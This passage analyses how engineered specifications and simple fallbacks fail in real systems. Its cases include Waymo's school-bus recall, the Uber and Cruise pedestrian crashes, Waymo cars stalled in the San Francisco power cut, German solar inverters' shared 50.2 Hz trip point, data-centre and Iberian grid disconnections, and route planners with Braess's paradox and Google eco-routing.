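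Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files for a recall. One software feature made the car stop for a school bus, and another kept it from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car waited for a bus, the software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the path.

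The second feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble began with a release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions caused the car to calculate that it was impeding a vehicle when it should have stayed still. Either a correct prediction or a correct order of priority would have kept it still. The wrong order did no harm until the new predictions brought the two features into conflict, so a test of either feature alone could easily have missed it.

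Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In a rulebook this would be a single change of rank, although it is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo's software stores its priorities as a ranked list. The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

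### How many violations, and when

The published counts differ because they cover different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations linked to the defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations documented by 24 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations by mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Austin school district | Tickets from August 2025 to early March 2026 | 25 |
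| Atlanta public schools | Violations | 6 |
| NHTSA | All incidents it identified | Confidential |

The figure of 19 comes from *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email in which Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times. The figure of 24 comes from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the figure of 25 from The Texas Tribune (2026). The Atlanta figure is in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

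Violations continued after the update. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, and according to School Transportation News the district's transport director counted two or three more violations afterwards. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, and according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

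One violation, on January 12, had a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then prompted a remote assistant, a person who helps with unclear situations, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

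Correcting the order of priority could not have prevented this violation, because a rule to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals has no effect once the software treats the signals as off. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped bus.

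In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, according to which "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Austin's tickets alone do not account for that. The district told Waymo on 20 November that five violations had occurred since the 5th, so if those five were among the 19, at least 14 of its 25 tickets were for incidents before the 5th. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents in other places, or ones that never led to a ticket.

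St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo, in its defence, says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only when a camera or a police officer records it and somebody acts on it. The causes of the later incidents are still unresolved, and the inquiry is not itself a finding that the fix failed.

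Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, argued in January that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers and that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). People do break this law often, and the Austin district records just over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But a fair comparison needs the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus, a figure NHTSA requested from Waymo. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Every car in a fleet repeats the same mistake until the company corrects the software.

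### Laws that state a purpose

The law on school buses is about as precise as traffic law gets, and Waymo still had to rank it against its other rules. Some of the newest laws on self-driving leave much more to manufacturers, stating how safe the driving should be and letting them work out the rules and numbers that achieve it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The wording resembles the test British courts use for careless driving. Companies cannot use the full authorisation scheme until the government finishes the principles and detailed regulations. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

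The UN has been preparing a similar global regulation on automated driving systems. It would require a system to be free of unreasonable risk, judged against a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to support their case for a system's safety with evidence and report on safety once the cars were in use. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum on vehicle regulations for a vote in June.

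Texas requires less. Since the end of May 2026, a company that wants to carry passengers without a driver has had to certify in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, The Texas Tribune reports. It must also give the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles.

There is a good case for letting manufacturers translate the purpose into engineered goals. They know what their sensors can detect and how their software fails, whereas a regulator who wrote every rule would have to foresee what could happen at every junction. A purpose also covers situations that no rule mentions. A car that drives past children getting off a bus falls short of the standard of a careful driver even if its code worked as intended, so the company can't defend itself by pointing to its own specification. A fixed number can also become a target, as when a manufacturer tunes a car to keep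 the minimum legal gap regardless of the weather.

But an inspector cannot measure "careful and competent" driving from a radar log. Somebody has to choose how hard to assume the car ahead might brake, and if the law doesn't set this value, a company that gains from closer gaps and faster trips will. Other road users would probably learn of the choice only after a crash, when a court asked whether it had been reasonable. Manufacturers could also choose different values, but the RSS proof that nobody crashes holds only if everyone drives within the same assumptions.

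Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked regulators to set the braking rates, and Censi and colleagues asked them to set the priorities, although both groups worked for companies that would otherwise have made those choices themselves. Giving these choices to a public body seems right, because the assumptions drivers make about each other and the ranking of one person's safety against another's affect people who never chose to ride in the car. The manufacturer can decide how the car detects a stop arm or plans a path, provided it has to show that the result works.

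UN Regulation 157, which covers lane-keeping systems, already does something like this. Its guidance describes a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that another car is cutting in, starts to brake 0.75 seconds later and reaches a deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared. An approval authority can compare the real system with this imaginary driver in the same cut-in, and ask why the system crashed if the driver would not have.

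## Setting emergency behaviour in cars and grid equipment

Engineers give self-driving cars and grid equipment a fallback, which is what the device does when it detects a fault or meets conditions its designers did not plan for. A self-driving car usually stops in some way, and grid equipment usually disconnects itself. Either action protects the device and whoever is next to it. But a stopped car blocks the road, and a disconnected generator no longer supplies power to the grid, so a fallback that is safe for one device can be dangerous for the street or the grid.

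### Why fallbacks are simple

A fallback has to work even when part of the machine has failed. A car can't use a failed main computer to plan its response, so engineers choose the response beforehand and keep it simple enough to run on whatever still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, sorted the faults in its cars into five levels. The engineering firm Exponent lists these levels in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator that oversees robotaxi services.

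| Level | Condition of the car | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs servicing | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Fault in a safety system that the car can tolerate | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
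| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Simple fallbacks are predictable. A firefighter who knows that a disabled car will stay still can safely walk up to it. Simple fallbacks are also fast and easy to test, like other low-level goals. A response that depended on the details of each emergency would need a test for every kind of emergency. A grid device that waited for instructions from a control room might act too late, or never receive them if the emergency had cut the connection.

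Designers choose the response long before the emergency, so, like any specification, it depends on their assumptions about the surroundings. Those assumptions can be wrong from the start or become wrong as more devices use the same response.

### Uber's one-second wait

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

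The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. A correct label would have helped only partly, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it had to track someone steadily as a pedestrian before it could predict that they would cross.

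The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash, but it was programmed to hold off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard each time would have been dangerous. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for most of the previous five seconds.

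When the one-second period ended, the software determined that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and started to slow gently before hitting the woman at 39 mph.

Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second of braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking at once under that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20. Under the new limit, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

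Uber's design assumed that the operator would be watching the road. The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed to it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, which left the operator as the main protection. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from crossings, so the design's assumption that people would use crossings was wrong even in ordinary driving.

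After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable and kept Volvo's system switched on. The new software could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber also put a second operator in each car. When the company simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car detected the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The better prediction seems to have mattered more than the change to emergency braking, though Uber ran the simulation itself and the changes were meant to prevent this crash.

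Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so its results don't show whether unnecessary braking would have been a problem at 45 mph.

### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

Cruise's cars were designed to do more after a collision than stop immediately, and in October 2023 this made an accident worse. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. In a report that Cruise released, Exponent concluded that a human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably have hit her too.

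The software then had to choose between making an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was, and pulling over into the outermost lane. Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. The choice depended on what the car had hit and which part of the car was struck.

Just before the impact, the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software calculated that she had been beside the car, so it classified the crash as a side collision and selected the pullover. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from detecting this.

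The car stopped for good when a basic check on wheel rotation found that its left rear wheel had not turned as far as the others. The check, which was separate from the more sophisticated collision system that had started the movement, treated the mismatch as a fault and ordered an immediate stop.

The design relied on the assumptions that the car could tell where it had been hit and that it would be safe to move after a side impact. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A simpler rule, to stay still after any contact with a person, would not have required the car to locate the impact. It would leave more cars blocking traffic after minor knocks, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to drive over someone.

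Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. NHTSA records that the recall covered 950 vehicles and quotes Cruise as describing the defect as a risk that a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". *Cruise Llc*, a listing of the recall, states that Cruise had updated its supervised test cars and would repair the driverless ones before returning them to service. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The state's motor vehicle department accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pullover, which its staff had not explained in their first meeting with the department.

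### Waiting for an answer in a power cut

Somebody has to decide when a stopped car can move again. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

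This fallback assumes that an assistant will be free to answer, which is reasonable when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 25, the backlog grows by five cars a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request waits more than seven minutes for an answer. A power cut makes many cars request help at once, and the waiting cars hold up traffic.

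In its answers to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. There were few problems until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. During those 11 hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation checks. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the basic rule for dark signals usually worked.

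The consequences were serious in a few cases. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, spending more than two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold. One city employee was on the line for 53 minutes.

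SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency cautions that its records were never meant to measure the effect of these cars, which is hard to separate from that of the power cut. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need to ask for help less often. These changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake or a flood could confuse the cars in other ways and create a new backlog. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. Such plans and exercises would deal with the assumption more directly than further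 improving how cars handle dark signals.

Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

### Why German solar panels switched off together

Devices on the grid can act together without communicating, because they share the same alternating current. In Europe, the current completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz. This frequency rises when power stations produce more than people use, because their generators speed up, and falls when they produce too little. A small solar installation can therefore detect a surplus anywhere on the continent by measuring the frequency at its own connection.

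Grid rules use such measurements to define two settings. A trip setting is the frequency or voltage at which a device must disconnect to protect the equipment and anyone working on nearby lines. A ride-through setting is the disturbance a device must tolerate while staying connected, so that the grid does not suddenly lose it.

In 2005 and 2006 Germany began requiring generators on its low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule made sense for one generator, since a rising frequency means there is too much power. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains that solar power was a negligible part of Germany's supply when the rule was introduced. By mid-2012 the country had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

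This meant that on a sunny day, a modest surplus of power could cause a large shortage. Germany's economics ministry (BMWi) estimates in *Grid-related ancillary services* that about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity would have shut down, equivalent to 9 to 13 large power stations. That is three times the 3 gigawatts that the reserve for the whole connected European grid could replace. Döring gives a worst case of 14 gigawatts.

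The grid frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz during large disturbances in 2003 and 2006. Both happened at night, when solar panels produce nothing, so neither showed how the rule would affect the grid once there were many panels.

### One trip point or sixteen

The danger came from the shared threshold. Suppose the sun is shining on 9 gigawatts of solar capacity when a fault leaves the grid with 2 gigawatts more power than people are using, and the frequency starts to rise. For simplicity, assume that no other generator reduces its output.

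If every solar installation disconnects at 50.2 hertz, the grid loses all 9 gigawatts at once, and the surplus of 2 gigawatts becomes a shortage of 7. The reserve covers 3, so operators have to cut off customers who are using the remaining 4.

Now suppose the trip points run from 50.25 to 51.00 hertz in steps of 0.05 hertz, with an equal share of the capacity at each. This gives 16 groups of 0.56 gigawatts each.

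| | Shared trip point | Staggered trip points |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus at the start | 2 GW | 2 GW |
| Frequency at which the rise ends | 50.2 Hz | 50.4 Hz |
| Solar power that disconnects | 9 GW | 2.25 GW |
| Shortage that results | 7 GW | 0.25 GW |
| Shortage after using the 3 GW reserve | 4 GW | None |

Disconnecting three groups does not quite remove the surplus. Disconnecting a fourth creates a tiny shortage, so the frequency stops rising and the other 12 groups stay connected. In practice, the frequency might pass a few more trip points before the first groups respond, but the reserve could still cover the shortage if eight groups disconnected. Each inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, still follows a rule as simple as the old one, with a different trip point.

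### Changing 300,000 thresholds

The staggered frequencies come from an ordinance Germany adopted in July 2012, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (2012). It allows eight trip points for inverters adjustable only in steps of 0.1 hertz, and eight more, halfway between those points, for inverters that allow finer steps. Grid operators had to spread the capacity evenly across the frequencies.

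The ordinance required inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, with staggering as the fallback where this was not possible. The usual German curve cuts output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2, so at 50.4 hertz an installation loses 8% of its output instead of all of it. Inverters that would have had to be replaced to do either were exempt.

The ordinance also let an inverter with a staggered trip point reconnect once the frequency had fallen back to that point, but only after at least 30 seconds. Otherwise thousands of installations might have switched on and off repeatedly, or all returned together, like batteries and car chargers that start at once when electricity becomes cheap.

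Changing one number required a large retrofit programme because technicians had to visit most of the sites. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by a forum of German network engineers, estimated that about 315,000 installations on the low-voltage network needed the work, at a total cost of €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 each. At the 8,500 to 11,000 visits a month that FNN thought possible, the job would take about three years. Döring puts the number of installations at 400,000. Network charges and a levy on electricity bills covered the cost, so the owners didn't pay for the work themselves.

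Installations above 100 kilowatts had to be retrofitted by the end of August 2013, and the smallest ones covered, those just above 10 kilowatts, by the end of 2014. *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (pv magazine, 2014) reported delays for the mid-sized installations because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers were involved. According to pv Europe, a trade publication, operators have since retrofitted all the older installations above 10 kilowatts. Smaller ones were exempt, which is tolerable as long as the combined output of those with the old setting cannot exceed the reserve.

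Changing a fallback can create problems for people who depend on it. Network companies use emergency generators to supply a neighbourhood while they repair its connection, and these generators relied on the old rule. FNN found that they would need adjusting too, at a cost of up to €2 million.

Germany also had a problem at low frequencies. BMWi found that 27 gigawatts of wind, biomass and other plants would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. Low frequency means the grid already has too little power, so each plant that disconnects makes the shortage worse, and staggering the disconnections would only slow the collapse. The remedy is to keep plants connected for longer. The 2012 ordinance had lowered the trip point for solar installations to 47.5 hertz, and in December 2014 the government approved an amendment to change the settings at about 21,000 other plants.

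### Data centres that left the grid together

Large consumers, too, can cause trouble by disconnecting. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid within a short time, although it could still supply them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, traced the event to a failed lightning arrester on a high-voltage line.

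Equipment on the line tried to reconnect it several times, as its designers intended, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, and the attempts produced six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. The backup power systems in data centres can ride through a single dip like this. But some count the dips and, after three within a minute, switch the building to its own batteries and generators until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand.

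A single data centre can sensibly treat three voltage dips in a minute as a warning that its supply may be about to fail. In this case, the dips came from a single broken line that the grid was already isolating. Because many data centres used similar settings, they disconnected together, which left the grid with too much power and raised its voltage and frequency. Operators brought the voltage back down and there was no blackout. But the risk grows with the number of data centres, as it did with German solar panels.

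NERC published its review in January 2025 and warned that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for the loss of so much demand. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending how utilities should connect, study and operate large loads. Utilities had to report back but did not have to follow the recommendations. A ride-through requirement would go further and oblige data centres to stay connected through the short voltage dips that normally occur when a grid clears a fault.

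### Fixed settings in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage rose out of control. The expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, found that two kinds of fixed setting were among the many factors in the blackout.

Reactive power is the part of an alternating current that does no useful work over a full cycle but affects the voltage. A plant can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output. A fixed ratio is simple and easy to check, but it meant that the plants did not absorb more as the voltage rose, and absorbed less whenever their output fell.

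The other was protective disconnection, in which plants disconnect when the voltage is too high for their equipment. Some did so while the voltage on the main transmission network was still within its permitted range. Plants that had been absorbing reactive power stopped when they disconnected, which raised the voltage further for the rest, and more of them disconnected.

Staggered trip points would have been a poor remedy here. They work at 50.2 hertz because every solar installation that switches off reduces the surplus. In Spain every plant that switched off made the problem worse, as it would in Germany at 49.5 hertz. A better remedy is for plants to tolerate higher voltages for longer and adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes. In June 2025 Spain's regulator approved rules that allow wind and solar plants to control voltage in this way.

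## Travel time, fuel and carbon in route planners

The quickest route for one driver may become slow once thousands follow the same navigation advice, a collective problem like that of the German solar panels with a shared trip point. Even for a single driver, a planner needs a definition of the best route, because the quickest route may not use the least fuel.

### How a planner finds the cheapest path

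A route planner stores the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links. Each link has a number, such as the minutes it takes to drive. The planner searches for the path with the lowest total.

Checking every path across a city would take far too long, so planners use a search that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, or faster versions of it. The search always extends the partial route with the lowest total so far, whether in time, fuel or carbon. Suppose a driver can leave home for junction P, 4 minutes away, or junction Q, 6 minutes away. P is 1 minute from Q and 9 from the office, and Q is 5 from the office. The search extends the route to P first, finds that going through P reaches Q in 5 minutes instead of 6, and then continues from Q to the office for a total of 10 minutes.

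1. The search settles P first, at 4 minutes, because any other way there would begin with the 6 minutes to Q.
2. From P it finds a way to Q that takes 5 minutes in total, which replaces the direct 6, and a way to the office that takes 13.
3. From Q it finds a way to the office that takes 10 minutes, which replaces the 13.

This always finds the lowest total as long as no link has a negative cost, so most of the difficulty lies in getting the costs right. Google Maps predicts them from its users' current movements and historical data (Wang, 2026, *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*). In September 2026 it showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the app sent drivers down a single-track country road instead, and that people in three Perthshire villages could not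 get out. A perfect search would have made the same mistake, because the assumption that the A9 was closed was false.

### Minutes, litres and an exchange rate

If the links carry litres of fuel instead of minutes, the same search finds the most economical route. A planner can also blend the two:

cost = minutes + *k* × litres

The weight *k* is the number of minutes a driver would give up to save one litre of fuel. Suppose a motorway route takes 30 minutes and uses 3.0 litres, and a more direct road takes 33 minutes and uses 2.6 litres.

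| *k* (minutes per litre) | Motorway | Direct road | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 33.0 | Motorway |
| 3 | 39.0 | 40.8 | Motorway |
| 10 | 60.0 | 59.0 | Direct road |

The choice changes at 7.5 minutes per litre. If petrol costs $1 a litre and the driver's time is worth $20 an hour, a litre is worth only 3 minutes, so the planner chooses the motorway. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and adding a charge for that carbon would change the route only if the charge exceeded about $650 a tonne. A planner that values time at ordinary wages will therefore save carbon mainly where the economical route is almost as quick. (An electric car's carbon also depends on the marginal emissions rate, the extra carbon dioxide released per additional kilowatt-hour, when it charges.)

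A route planner can also minimise fuel use while limiting the extra travel time. Huang and Peng (2018), in *Eco-Routing based on a Data Driven Fuel Consumption Model*, tried this using six months of driving data from 2,000 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and software that calculated the fuel used on each trip. With the limit in place, the routes kept most of the fuel saving and added very little travel time.

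Google uses a similar rule. According to Google's *AI for sustainability*, a model predicts how much fuel or energy each route would use. If the route that uses the least is not the fastest, Google Maps recommends it when the saving is meaningful and the extra driving time is small. The app shows both routes and lets the driver choose.

### How much fuel the economical route saves

Google estimates that this feature prevented more than 3 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, equivalent to taking about 700,000 petrol cars off the road for a year. ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe* gives an estimate of 2.7 million tonnes for 2024 and reports that the feature is used for 500 million trips a month, or a little under half a kilogram saved per trip.

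Google calculates the saving by subtracting the fuel used on the chosen routes from the fuel it predicts those drivers would have used on the fastest routes. Nobody can measure the second amount, because nobody drove those trips. A commuter who always takes the economical road home would count as a saving, much as a regular customer who sees an ad counts as a sale for it, even if neither changed what they did. The number of users is an even weaker guide to the effect. Google reports that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025 and saved 2.1 million litres in total, or about 47 millilitres each for the month.

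There still seems to be no independent road test of Google's feature that measures fuel in the tank. *A Holistic Approach for Equity-aware Carbon Reduction of Ridesharing Platforms* (2024) comes closest, with an outside analysis of 44,794 trips. The economical routes added less than 1% to distance and less than 2.5% to time, but did not always save much fuel. The analysis used Google's fuel figures, so it can't show whether they are accurate.

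Other work also suggests fuel savings of a few per cent. *Vehicular Communication and Mobility Sustainability* (2019) credits an early system in Lund, Sweden, with an average saving of 4%, and *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a comparison that found about 5%. Saving time often saves fuel anyway. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a traffic simulation of Salt Lake City, ordinary real-time navigation cut its users' travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%.

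All these savings come from comparing routes for a single driver. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* points out that minimising each driver's own emissions is different from minimising the total. If many drivers move to the economical road, it becomes congested, and every car on it burns more fuel per mile.

### How a free shortcut makes everyone late

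The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that the same conflict can arise with travel time. In a standard version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The links from Start to A and from B to End are narrow and take *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of drivers on the link. The links from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

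Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to use it covers both narrow links in about 40 minutes. Other drivers follow, and an app that minimises each user's travel time will send them the same way. Once all 4,000 use the shortcut, each narrow link takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by switching back, because one narrow and one wide link would take 85 minutes.

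The drivers as a group do best when 500 of them take the shortcut and the other 3,500 split evenly between the two original routes. Each narrow link then carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes.

| Pattern | Original routes | Shortcut | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 65 min | – | 65 min |
| Each driver takes the fastest route | Unused | 80 min | 80 min |
| Lowest total for everyone | 67.5 min | 45 min | 64.7 min |

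The price of anarchy is the total travel time when all drivers choose their own routes, divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24, so selfish routing makes the total nearly a quarter higher than it needs to be. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 if the delay on every link rises linearly with traffic.

A planner can produce the best pattern by running the same search with different link weights. One more driver on a narrow link adds 1/100 of a minute to the trip of each of the *T* drivers there, or *T*/100 minutes in total. Adding this to the driver's own travel time of *T*/100 gives a link weight of 2*T*/100. With 2,250 cars on each narrow link, every route from Start to End then has a total weight of 90, so the search finds no better route for any driver.

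The delay that a driver causes others is harder to calculate on real roads. *Evaluating Alternative Strategies for Traffic Reduction in Los Angeles*, from the National Center for Sustainable Transportation, describes an estimate based on more than 19,000 commutes, which treated crashes on nearby roads as sudden changes in demand. At peak times, one extra trip slowed traffic by 0.22% on average. That adds only about four seconds to a half-hour trip, but across 500 drivers it adds up to about 33 minutes.

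### Highway traffic on residential streets

A planner that considers only travel time will send drivers down a side street whenever it is quicker. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) notes that this can mean leaving a highway for local streets to save a few minutes. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* describes how apps sent highway traffic through narrow residential streets in Leonia, New Jersey. Unlike the drivers diverted from the A9, those in Leonia may have saved time. The fault was in the planner's requirement, which did not include the effect on residents.

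The harm to streets is greater because apps give many drivers the same advice. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic in three cities while raising the share of drivers who followed a service, such as Google Maps or TomTom, from none to all in steps of 10%. Wider use concentrated traffic on fewer roads. Competition between apps would not help much, since routes from different services were 68% to 97% alike.

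One fix is to add a time penalty to residential streets. With a five-minute penalty, the planner leaves the highway for a side street only when that saves more than five minutes. A town can also lower a speed limit or close a street, which makes the street slower or unavailable in every app that keeps its map up to date. But these measures move traffic to other roads. The survey of recommender systems describes simulations of San Francisco, New York, London and Manila in which planners avoided areas with more accidents or crime. This pushed traffic into other areas and made the routes more complicated.

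Another fix is to add a penalty to a road each time the planner assigns a car to it. *Gridlock Models with the IBM Mega Traffic Simulator* (2024) tested this on a grid of 51 by 51 roads. When 100 trips between the same two corners used Dijkstra's search without the penalty, they followed a single path. When each trip added a penalty to the roads it used, the trips spread across the map and the average time fell by a few per cent. A square grid is the ideal case for this method, because it has an enormous number of equally short routes.

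Travel times can also change too quickly. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that widespread app use can make traffic swing back and forth between highways, as drivers keep switching to whichever looks faster. The paper's remedy is to limit how quickly drivers respond to congestion, which plays a similar role to the waiting time before German inverters reconnect.

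### Google's trial in ten cities

Google tested a version of these link penalties on real drivers in ten large US cities. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) explain in *The power of collaboration* that the team penalized about 100 congested road segments in each city in Google Maps. The planner then ranked alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road higher. The recommended route changed for under 2% of the trips the team observed.

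For six months, the team alternated between days with the penalties and days without them across each whole city. Randomising individuals, as Facebook does to measure its ads, would have missed much of the benefit, because drivers in the control group would also have had emptier roads.

| Roads | Typical change on days with penalties |
|---|---|
| Targeted segments | Speed up by about 2%; fuel consumption rate down by 0.5% to 1.0% |
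| All affected segments, including those that took the diverted cars | Speed up by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times |

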